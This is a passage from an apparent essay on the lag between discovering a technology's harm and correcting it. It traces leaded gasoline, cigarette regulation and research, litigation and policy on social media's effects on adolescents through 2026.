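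Critics questioned how the team had selected children and whether it had properly separated the effect of lead from that of family background. An expert panel for the EPA concluded in 1983 that the study neither supported nor refuted the claim about low doses. Needleman reanalyzed the data and found much the same result. In 1991 two psychologists who had testified for the lead industry accused him of scientific misconduct, and a university hearing board cleared him the following year. Needleman and Gee describe the industry's campaign as character assassination, though Needleman is an interested party. Many later studies in several countries also found that children with more lead in their bodies had lower scores, so the finding does not depend on him alone.

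The study therefore did not start the phase-out, but it strengthened the case for deeper cuts.

### From the first cuts to the last pump

Implementation was fast by comparison. As drivers replaced old cars and refiners used less lead, the amount of lead in American gasoline fell by half between 1976 and 1980. A national health survey that took blood samples over the same years found that the average American's blood lead had fallen by 37%. Between 1975 and 1984, lead use in gasoline dropped by 73% and the level of lead in the air dropped by 71%. The EPA concluded that the connection was causal.

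In 1985 the agency lowered the limit for leaded gasoline further, from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5 that July and to 0.1 at the start of 1986. The ban on leaded fuel for ordinary road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, but small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

The amount of lead in people's blood had fallen substantially by about 1980. The correction took about 55 years if Henderson and his colleagues offered credible evidence in 1925, or 15 years if credible evidence began with Patterson in 1965. The shorter figure probably understates the institutions' delay, because the government had left the research to the industry, which is partly why the evidence came late.

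Other countries could use the American results, but many took decades to follow. Japan moved early, and by 1981 less than 3% of the gasoline sold there contained lead. A United Nations partnership launched in 2002 aimed to end leaded gasoline worldwide by the end of 2008. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, almost 50 years after the first American health rule.

### New Zealand had the evidence

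New Zealand is a useful second test because people there could draw on existing knowledge of the hazard. Government advisers called for a phase-down of lead in 1974, when the country's gasoline contained 0.84 grams per liter, more than any other country's. In 1981, years after American regulators had acted, the Toxic Substances Board advised removing lead as soon as practicable on health grounds.

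For *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, Wilson and Horrocks (2008) searched official archives to find out why New Zealand took so long to phase out lead. In 1983 the Ministry of Energy proposed waiting for a national survey of blood lead. Other officials and politicians said that New Zealand's air was too clean for foreign findings to apply, although lead levels in central Auckland and Christchurch exceeded the American standard. A newly elected Labour government decided in 1984 to introduce unleaded gasoline, and the phase-out began in 1986. Regular gasoline became unleaded in 1987, but the higher-octane grade still contained lead.

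In 1988, researchers who had followed New Zealand children as they grew up published strong local evidence. One study linked higher blood lead to behavior problems, and another found that children with more lead in their teeth were more inattentive and did worse on every measure of school performance. Kehoe's rule required this kind of evidence, which the committee of 1926 had lacked. New Zealand still took another eight years to remove the last leaded gasoline from sale.

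Associated Octel, the British company that supplied the additive, used some of those years to lobby. It had already advised officials not to place air monitors at busy junctions, because it thought the readings there caused unnecessary alarm. An Australian chemist who visited in 1981 to discuss lead found that politicians and officials had already received a critique of his research. In the 1990s Octel ran advertisements linking unleaded fuel to cancer through benzene, another component of gasoline. In late 1994 the energy minister began to waver, citing benzene and claims that lead was less harmful than people thought.

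The government also caused delays. At least eight departments and advisory bodies took part, and in 1990 reporters had trouble finding out which ministry was responsible for the phase-down. Engineering was also a constraint, because the country had to modify its only refinery to produce high-octane unleaded fuel. But the refinery's managers complained that they could not get clear instructions from the government.

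Engineering and economic considerations finally prompted the phase-out, much as they had in the United States. A 1988 analysis found that a wholly unleaded supply would probably pay for itself by 1996 through less engine wear and access to newer engines. New Zealand ended sales in 1996, while people were still arguing about the health evidence. Horrocks had done paid work on the issue for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and he did most of the archival research, so some of the judgments about Octel and the officials may be harsh. But the dates are undisputed, and they show that most of the delay came after the harm was detected. New Zealand had more than a decade to learn from other countries, and its institutions spent much of that time asking for further proof.

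### How much harm the delay did

Estimates of the total damage are large and uncertain. In 2022, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or roughly 2.6 per person. They estimated that more than 170 million people had blood lead levels in early childhood above 5 micrograms per deciliter, a threshold for concern at the time. The losses were largest among people born in the 1960s and 1970s, when gasoline use was high and most gasoline contained lead.

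These figures cover lead from every source, including paint and water pipes, so they overstate the effect of gasoline alone. The researchers inferred children's exposure from gasoline consumption for the years before national blood surveys began in 1976. They also used results from much smaller studies to convert blood lead levels into IQ points.

Gasoline's share of the lead in people's blood is hard to estimate. Between 1976 and 1980, Americans' blood lead fell 37% after a 50% cut in gasoline lead. If nothing else had changed, gasoline would have supplied about three-quarters of the lead in their blood. Other sources were probably shrinking too, so that estimate is probably too high. A New Zealand scientist who reviewed the evidence in 1986 put the share at one-third or more. Whatever the share, the harm to children's brains is mostly permanent, and much of the lead that cars emitted is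 still in the soil, where children can take it in.

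## Cigarettes

Researchers studying lead needed about forty years to produce evidence that seriously challenged the gasoline industry. By contrast, scientists had strong evidence by 1950 that smoking caused lung cancer, and much larger studies confirmed it within a few years. Yet about the same share of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s as in the mid-1940s, and the share did not fall to half that level until about 2005.

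### How latency hid the harm

Manufactured cigarettes largely replaced pipes and cigars in the first decades of the twentieth century, and by the end of the First World War they were common among young British men. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 30 years after a person starts smoking, and sometimes much later. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from the disease rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, by which time smoking was an ordinary part of adult life.

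When a product's harm takes years to appear, more of it stays hidden if the product spreads quickly. Suppose the number of smokers doubles every ten years and cancer takes 25 years to appear. The deaths doctors see in a given year then come from a smoking population less than a fifth the size of the current one. If the number doubled only every 20 years, that fraction would be about two-fifths, and doctors would see more of the problem. A slower spread of cigarettes would therefore have exposed fewer people before anyone noticed the harm, which supports the case for slowing technological change.

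When doctors did notice the rise in lung cancer, some attributed it to better diagnosis, and others suspected car exhaust or newly tarred roads. A 1939 German study had already linked the disease to tobacco. Only 3 of its 86 male lung cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men of similar age. But *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that the English-language literature rarely cited the German work until much later, partly because of the Second World War.

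### The studies of 1950

In 1950 five research teams published case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, used patients from twenty London hospitals. For each of 709 patients with lung cancer, interviewers found a patient of the same sex and five-year age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital, and questioned both about their smoking.

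Almost all the men had smoked, including those without cancer. A similar problem had misled Kehoe, who found lead in everyone he examined, but here there were a few non-smokers for comparison. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The first group therefore had about 324 smokers for every non-smoker, and the second had about 23. Dividing 324 by 23 gives about 14, so smokers were roughly 14 times as likely to develop the disease.

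Doll and Hill could also compare heavy smokers with light ones. They estimated that the risk rose roughly in proportion to the amount smoked, and that people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had perhaps 50 times the risk of non-smokers. They called these estimates speculative.

An obvious weakness of the study was that the interviewers usually knew which patients had lung cancer and might have pressed them harder about smoking. But doctors had wrongly diagnosed lung cancer in 209 of the patients interviewed. Those patients reported smoking about as much as the other patients without lung cancer, and much less than the patients who had it. If the interviewers had exaggerated the smoking of supposed lung cancer patients, these 209 would have looked like heavy smokers too.

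In the United States, the medical student Ernst Wynder and the surgeon Evarts Graham compared 605 men who had lung cancer with 882 other male hospital patients. Of the men with cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of hospital patients of the same ages. About half of the men with cancer had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day for the previous 20 years, compared with 19% of the others.

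Doctors did not immediately accept these results. Thun writes in *When truth is unwelcome* that this was partly because most doctors and scientists smoked. Some of the caution was reasonable, because case-control studies were unfamiliar and depend on people's memories. Graham had been a skeptic and a heavy smoker. He stopped smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

### Following the doctors

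Researchers had to record people's smoking habits first, then wait to see who fell ill, to avoid relying on memory. In 1951 Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to British doctors, who would be easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practice. About two-thirds of the men they asked, 34,439 in all, gave usable answers. By 1954 the doctors who smoked were dying of lung cancer more often than those who didn't. An American Cancer Society study of nearly 188,000 men soon found a similar link, and Wynder and Graham produced tumors in mice by painting their skin with tar from cigarette smoke. In 1957 the US Surgeon General said publicly that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

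Scientists still did not know how many smokers the habit would kill. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports on 50 years of following the same doctors. Among those in their seventies and eighties, smokers had death rates 16% higher than non-smokers in the 1950s and 183% higher in the 1990s. The older generation had taken up cigarettes later or smoked them less heavily, so the early figures greatly understated the harm of lifelong smoking. Smoking killed about half of the men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes, and as a group they died about ten years earlier than non-smokers.

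Nobody could have calculated the full harm of smoking in 1954, because it became clear only with time. But governments already had enough reason to act, since lung cancer alone was killing thousands of people a year in Britain.

### What the manufacturers did with the time

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the cancer research. They hired John W. Hill, who headed a large public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill persuaded them to fund science instead of avoiding it. They could then support skeptics and keep the question looking open.

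On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health, promised to put people's health above every other consideration, and announced a research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The promise of research gave smokers a reason to wait for the results before quitting.

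Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how company lawyers later helped choose and control the research. They funded reviews and studies of other possible influences on health, such as genes, stress and low-protein diets. Some of these questions were legitimate, and Bero points out that industry-funded studies did not consistently use worse methods. But a company can pay for sound research and still mislead people through the questions it asks and the results it withholds. Brandt's *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) argues that the campaign worked by creating financial ties between the industry and academic scientists.

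Unlike the lead industry, which had paid for nearly all the research on its additive, the tobacco companies faced plenty of independent evidence and had to stop people from accepting it. A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo stated the aim: "Doubt is our product."

The federal government sued the major cigarette companies in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that they had broken the federal racketeering law. She found that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed benefits of low-tar cigarettes. The companies' own documents showed that they knew much of what they denied. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling, but the companies did not begin publishing the corrections she had ordered until November 2017.

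The ruling is strong evidence that the companies intended to delay acceptance of the harm, but weaker evidence of how much delay they caused. Smokers were addicted, many doctors smoked, tobacco supported farmers and jobs, and governments collected tobacco taxes, so some years would probably have been lost even without a campaign. Still, the companies publicly asked for more time to do research and kept selling cigarettes in the meantime. Cigarette consumption per American adult rose by about a fifth between 1950 and its peak in 1963.

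### The Surgeon General's report and the law that followed

Surgeon General Luther Terry appointed a committee of ten experts and let the tobacco companies object to any nominee. The committee reviewed thousands of studies, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and called for remedial action. Terry released its report on 11 January 1964, fourteen years after the first large studies. The report contained little new evidence, but it made it the government's official position that smoking was a health risk.

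The Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, then moved to require strong health warnings on packs and in advertisements. Congress intervened by passing the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required every pack from January 1966 to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies accepted this weak national rule, and the law protected them from stronger ones. It barred states and cities from requiring any other health warning on packs, and for several years it prevented any authority from requiring warnings in advertisements.

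The tobacco industry also promoted voluntary agreements to avoid binding rules and keep its access to governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a major company based in Britain, as evidence that companies knew the agreements they promoted did not work.

The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising shows that a seemingly tougher measure can have unexpected effects. In 1967 federal regulators told broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. Cigarette consumption per adult fell over the next three years. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 2 January 1971. The ban also ended most of the free anti-smoking messages, and consumption rose slightly until 1973. It may still have reduced smoking in the long run by keeping advertisements away from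 children.

Congress had the power to regulate cigarettes much more strictly throughout these years, but the Food and Drug Administration had no clear authority over them until Congress granted it in 2009.

### Smoke-free laws and the 1998 settlement

Progress came partly from evidence that smoking also harmed non-smokers. Researchers began finding this evidence in the 1970s, and a large study in 1981 linked other people's smoke to lung cancer. The industry could no longer describe smoking only as an adult's own choice. Cities and states restricted smoking in workplaces, restaurants and other indoor places, often well before the federal government acted.

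The companies defended themselves as they had in the 1950s. At a 1988 meeting in London, the industry discussed teams of scientists in several countries whose work would "keep the controversy alive", according to notes that Bero quotes. When the Environmental Protection Agency assessed second-hand smoke, the companies submitted so many comments that they probably delayed its report. Some of the criticisms were valid and led the agency to improve the report, which is one reason regulators find this tactic hard to counter.

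State governments then sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop some forms of marketing, including billboards and cartoon characters. They passed much of the cost on to smokers through higher prices, so the settlement worked partly like a tax. The states have spent only a small share of the money on reducing smoking.

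The settlement also dealt with the doubt campaign. It released millions of internal documents, and *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains that it dissolved three industry research bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee. Kessler's 2006 ruling barred the companies from rebuilding them under other names. Unlike the scientists of the 1950s, the courts could compel the companies to disclose what they knew.

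### Which measures reduced smoking

About 42% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s. The rate was 23.3% in 2000 and 10.8% in 2023, according to the American Lung Association's *Cuts to Federal Tobacco Prevention Efforts Put U.S. Lives at Risk* (2026). The Associated Press article *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) reports a fall to 9.9% in 2024 and a preliminary 9% in 2025.

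The smoking rate fell faster after 2000. In relative terms, it fell by about 1.7% a year between 1965 and 2000 and by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2025. Higher prices and smoke-free laws spread during the later period, but so did e-cigarettes, which about 7% of adults now use. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, because they overlapped and smoking also became less socially acceptable.

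Of the measures against smoking, price increases have the best evidence. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% price increase reduces cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4%, because some smokers quit and others smoke less. In 2002, Fichtenberg and Glantz reviewed 26 studies of smoke-free workplaces and found that complete bans were associated with a smoking rate 3.8 percentage points lower. The effects of warnings and education are harder to isolate, but both probably helped build public support for taxes and indoor bans.

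Governments had a partly effective remedy for smoking, tobacco tax, before scientists had established the harm, and it required no new invention. Doll and Hill mentioned in their 1950 paper that a steep rise in British tobacco duty in 1947 had led many people to cut down sharply, though often only for a few months. They mentioned it because it complicated their questions about smoking habits.

### A success for slow adaptation?

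Bernardi and colleagues use British smoking as an example of a society adapting to a harmful product. Smoking in the United States fell by nearly four-fifths in sixty years without a general ban, which gives that view some support. A free society may need time to change a habit that many adults enjoy and find hard to give up. Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented about 8 million premature deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2012.

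They also estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans over the same period. By those figures, tobacco control prevented a little under a third of the smoking deaths that would otherwise have occurred. HealthDay reports an estimate by the British doctors study's researchers that tobacco killed about 6 million people in Britain and 60 million across the developed world in the fifty years to 2004. Faster action could have prevented much of this harm, but not all of it, because many of the victims had already smoked for decades by 1950. In the doctors study, men who stopped at 40 gained about nine years of life, those who stopped at 50 gained six, and those who stopped at 60 gained three, so each decade of delay between those ages shortened a smoker's life by about three years.

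If measured from 1950 to about 2005, when the American smoking rate had halved, the correction lag was about 55 years, close to the longer estimate for leaded gasoline. Scientists detected most of the harm in the first few years. Manufacturers later added filters and sold low-tar brands, but a cigarette in 1990 was dangerous for much the same reasons as one in 1950. The delay therefore wasn't caused by technology changing too fast for the law, as Ogburn's theory of cultural lag might suggest, and slower innovation after 1950 would have made little difference to it.

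### Smoking policy in 2026

Fewer than one in ten American adults now smoke, but tobacco still kills more than 490,000 Americans a year, according to the American Lung Association, because many of the deaths result from smoking decades ago. In 2025 the federal government nevertheless all but eliminated the Office on Smoking and Health at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had coordinated national reporting on smoking and helped fund state programs.

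Federal surveys of smoking continued, but the government stopped publishing regular analyses of the results. Outside researchers calculated the 9.9% rate for 2024 from the survey data, according to CIDRAP's *Public Health Alerts*. The CDC released the preliminary 2025 figure in May 2026. The Food and Drug Administration published raw data from its 2025 youth survey without comment, then released findings in June showing that 1.4% of middle and high school students used cigarettes, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA* (2026). It is too early to know whether the cuts will slow the decline in smoking, but gaps in reporting would make a reversal harder to notice.

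Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026 and makes it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 (UK Government, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*, 2026). The age of sale will rise by one year every year from January 2027. New Zealand passed a similar ban in 2022, but a new government repealed it before it took effect. The British law still lets older smokers buy cigarettes. The first people it covers will not turn 50 until 2059, so most of the deaths it might prevent would otherwise have occurred in the second half of the century.

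## Social media and adolescents

Scientists eventually agreed that lead and cigarettes were very harmful, but they still disagree about how much social media harms adolescents, more than twenty years after Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004. *Social media and depression* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019. Few teenagers now go without it. The continued disagreement suggests that time and wide use are not enough to settle such questions.

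In an Australian court case in November 2026, government lawyers named seven suspected harms of social media: addictive use, poor sleep, depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts, disordered eating and worse ADHD symptoms, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law*. Most of the research concerns depression, anxiety and general well-being.

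### Small correlations in large surveys

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed three large surveys of American and British adolescents, with 355,358 participants in total. Researchers using such surveys must choose which questions measure well-being, which kinds of screen use count, and which other differences between teenagers to adjust for. With enough combinations, a researcher can find an alarming result or a reassuring one. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran thousands of defensible combinations and examined the full range of results, a method called specification curve analysis.

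"The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use" found that adolescents who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation. Scientific American reports that in one of the surveys the paper analyzed, the negative association with well-being was 2.7 times as strong for smoking marijuana as for technology use, and 4.3 times as strong for bullying.

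Social media use can explain very little of the variation in depression among teenagers and still do serious harm. In an invented example, 10% of teenagers use social media heavily, and 15% of these heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of the others. Heavy users have 1.5 times the others' risk of depression, yet heavy use explains only about 0.2% of the variation, because most teenagers are not heavy users and most depression has other causes. If heavy use caused the difference, it would add 5,000 cases of depression among a million teenagers.

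The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the best-known advocate of the view that social media harms adolescents, also objected that "digital technology" in this study included television. He and his colleagues looked at social media and girls separately and found correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain about 2% to 4% of the variation.

Correlations don't show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban* cites a US Surgeon General's advisory warning that more than three hours of use a day can double the risk of problems such as depression and anxiety. The study behind that figure followed about 6,600 American adolescents and adjusted for earlier mental health problems. It is therefore stronger evidence than a single survey, but heavy and light users may still differ in other ways.

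Surveys also lack an unexposed group, as Kehoe's lead studies did. When nearly every teenager uses social media, surveys mostly compare heavy users with lighter ones. If social media also harms light users, or harms teenagers without accounts by moving their friends' social lives online, the comparison leaves out much of the damage.

### Facebook reaches the colleges

Facebook's early history provides a better comparison, because the service spread from college to college before it opened to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used a long-running survey of students to compare the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. Suppose the share of depressed students rose from 25% to 28% in the first group and from 25% to 26% in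 the second. One point of the first group's increase presumably had some other cause, so Facebook would account for the remaining two.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health, probably because students compared themselves unfavorably with others. More students also said poor mental health had affected their academic work. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports increases of 9% in depression and 12% in generalized anxiety disorder. Other press accounts of the study give different percentages, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

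The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) praises the study's design but points out that Facebook in those years had little in common with current social media. It had profiles and friends but no feed or general photo sharing, and its users were college students, not thirteen-year-olds. The study is therefore good evidence that a social network can harm young people's mental health, but weaker evidence about what TikTok or Instagram does to children.

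Braghieri and colleagues could do this study only because Facebook spread in stages, which supports the argument that slower adoption helps people learn about a technology's effects. But nobody planned the stages as an experiment. The survey they used was already running for other reasons, and someone with access to it could probably have done much of the analysis before 2010. The study appeared in a journal in 2022, when hardly any colleges or schools were still without social media.

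### Paying people to stop

Experiments can separate cause from effect by randomly choosing who stops using social media. Before the 2018 American elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues recruited about 2,700 Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Deactivation freed about an hour a day for the average participant and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

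A larger team that included Allcott repeated the experiment with about 35,000 people before the 2020 election, working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Leaving Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by about 0.04. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, although the researchers considered this finding exploratory.

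All of these participants were adults, and each quit social media while most of their friends stayed. Haidt argues that quitting alone can be worse for a teenager than staying, because her friends' social life continues without her. If so, experiments on individuals understate the benefit of a whole class quitting together. But it's hard to know by how much, because hardly anyone has run the experiment with whole schools or towns.

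### Haidt and his critics

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that smartphones and social media replaced a childhood of play and face-to-face friendship between about 2010 and 2015. He points to the timing of the rise in adolescent depression. In a national American survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2011 to about 29% in 2021. Boys' rates rose less, and several other English-speaking countries saw similar increases. Haidt thinks no other explanation fits so many countries at once, and he cites the college study and the deactivation experiments as evidence of causation.

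The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that most studies find no effects, small effects or mixed effects, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media differently. Other critics question the trend itself. In 2011 American health authorities recommended yearly depression screening for adolescent girls, and in 2015 hospitals adopted a new system for coding injuries, so doctors may now record cases they used to miss. This could explain part of the increase in hospital figures, but it is a weaker objection to the results of surveys that ask teenagers directly about their symptoms.

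Reviews have not resolved the dispute. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, though it saw potential for harm to some individuals. In a 2024 review of 27 experiments, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had combined very short experiments, in which people may miss their phones, with ones lasting several weeks. They found benefits in the longer experiments.

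The evidence suggests that social media does a small amount of harm to adolescents on average, and plausibly more to some girls and heavy users. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence against cigarettes was in 1950. Still, a small average effect on hundreds of millions of adolescents would add up to a large harm, and parents and legislators have to decide what to do before the dispute ends.

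### The companies held the data

The effects of social media on teenagers have stayed uncertain largely because outside researchers lack access to the platforms' data, not because the effects are slow to appear or use is hard to measure. Experiments in which people deactivated their accounts found changes in mood within weeks, and the platforms record what each user sees, for how long and at what time of night. Outside researchers mostly have to ask teenagers how much time they spend online, which people estimate badly. A much better study would link the platforms' records to health surveys of the same teenagers, with their consent, but only the companies can supply the records.

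The companies instead withdrew some of the access that outsiders had. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that collected the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to the interface academics had used to gather posts, and began charging prices few of them could afford. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading. Meta offered a replacement but opened it to fewer people.

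None of these tools measured teenagers' mental health, so their loss explains little of the disagreement about it. But the closures showed that outsiders could study a platform only as long as its owner allowed it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right of access to platform data. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose, including risks to minors and to mental well-being. Researchers studying these risks can apply to a national regulator, which checks the project and its data protection and can then require the platform to provide internal data. This procedure has been available only since October 2025, so it will take time to produce results. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The United States has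 no comparable law.

### What Meta's own research found

Much of what the public knows about Meta's internal research comes from former employees and court cases. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that for each of eleven other problems, such as loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who struggled with it said Instagram helped than said Instagram made it worse. Both results depend on teenagers knowing what causes their moods.

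Court filings made public in November 2025 described a better study, in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen measured what happened when people left Facebook for a week in 2020. According to the filings, those who left reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, and one employee worried that this would make the company look like the tobacco companies. Meta later said that the method was flawed.

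The comparison with tobacco companies is only partly fair, because they were hiding knowledge about a deadly product, while the effect reported here resembles what Allcott had already published. But Meta could have repeated the study with many thousands of teenagers, at little cost, and published the result whatever it was.

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified in August 2026 that internal research had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed, according to the National Law Review. The states suing Meta also produced an internal document showing that only 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature that Instagram had promoted as a protection for them.

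### How the lawsuits got past Section 230

For many years, American lawsuits against social media companies rarely got far enough for plaintiffs to see such documents. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Judges often dismissed cases on this ground early, before the company had to hand over anything. The law thus protected companies from damages and kept evidence out of public view.

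Lawyers eventually found a way around Section 230 by suing over the design of the product. Parents who sue because an app showed their daughter posts about extreme dieting are asking the court to hold the company responsible for what other people wrote. By contrast, the lack of a proper age check is a flaw in the company's own product, which it could fix without reading or removing any posts. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Lemmon v. Snap*, a case about boys who died in a car crash while using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The court let their parents sue because Snap had built the filter itself.

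The boundary is still disputed, since an app's design often consists of deciding which posts to show. In 2023 the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees many of the cases, allowed claims about age checks, parental controls and appearance-altering filters but blocked claims about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms. In a later ruling on the states' lawsuits, she again held that Section 230 protected Meta in part, as reporter.gr's *Meta* describes. She let the states' claims about misleading safety statements, which were the company's own words rather than its users' posts, proceed because they were detailed enough. Families have since brought similar design claims over AI chatbots.

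### The verdicts and the settlement of 2026

Cases built on these arguments reached juries in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman known in court as KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. The jury awarded her $6 million, according to an Associated Press overview of 26 August carried by Boston 25 News. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial, and Meta and YouTube have appealed.

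In the same month a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed thousands of violations, with penalties of $375 million. The state had argued that the company knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm and set a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

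A jury has to decide within days or weeks whether the evidence makes a company's liability more likely than not, while scientists can wait for another study. The verdicts therefore don't settle the scientific dispute, but they made it expensive for the companies to wait until it is settled, with thousands of individual lawsuits and about 1,200 from school districts still pending.

On 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with dozens of states without admitting wrongdoing. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* puts the payment at about $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if other platforms accept comparable terms. Separate payments for legal costs and an older privacy scandal bring the maximum to about $17.6 billion, which is probably why the Associated Press reported up to $18 billion.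 Each year's share of the $12.2 billion equals only about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Hunton reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day, but the National Law Review described it as still awaiting her approval.

The settlement requires these changes, among others, for users under 18:

- Teenagers get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits.
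- Meta switches off notifications at night and during school hours, and hides the number of likes.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalized.
- An independent auditor checks whether Meta complies and can report to the states' attorneys general.

Default limits may work better than "Take a Break" did, because a teenager who does nothing now gets the protection. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the default limit would fall from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap joined. This clause addresses the fear that a company acting alone would lose teenagers to its competitors, the same fear that makes AI companies reluctant to slow down alone. Florida refused to join the settlement because its attorney general considered the terms too weak.

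The settlement will correct a harm only if teenagers become healthier as a result. The limits also apply only when Meta knows a user is under 18, and age checks have proved difficult in Australia.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia acted without waiting for the scientific dispute to end. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed families shortly before the law took effect and again three months later. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the results for 803 children aged 10 to 15.

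| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only about a twentieth. Children can watch YouTube without an account or borrow a parent's. Evasion was part of the problem, since 37% of the children who still had accounts said they had listed their age as 16 or older. But many kept their accounts without evading anything, as half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly.

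The platforms' own figures looked much better. Social Media Today reported that they had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to children under 16. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the total must include several accounts for many children, and probably some unused accounts.

Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, their offline activities or their problems with online use. This can't show that social media is harmless, because most were still using it. Some changes were unwelcome. Children used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%. But fewer children thought that everyone their age was on social media or that those without it were missing out. If Haidt is right that teenagers stay because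 their friends do, this change in attitudes may matter more in the long run than the first drop in accounts.

A separate study at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, and the researchers found insufficient evidence of a substantial early effect, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*.

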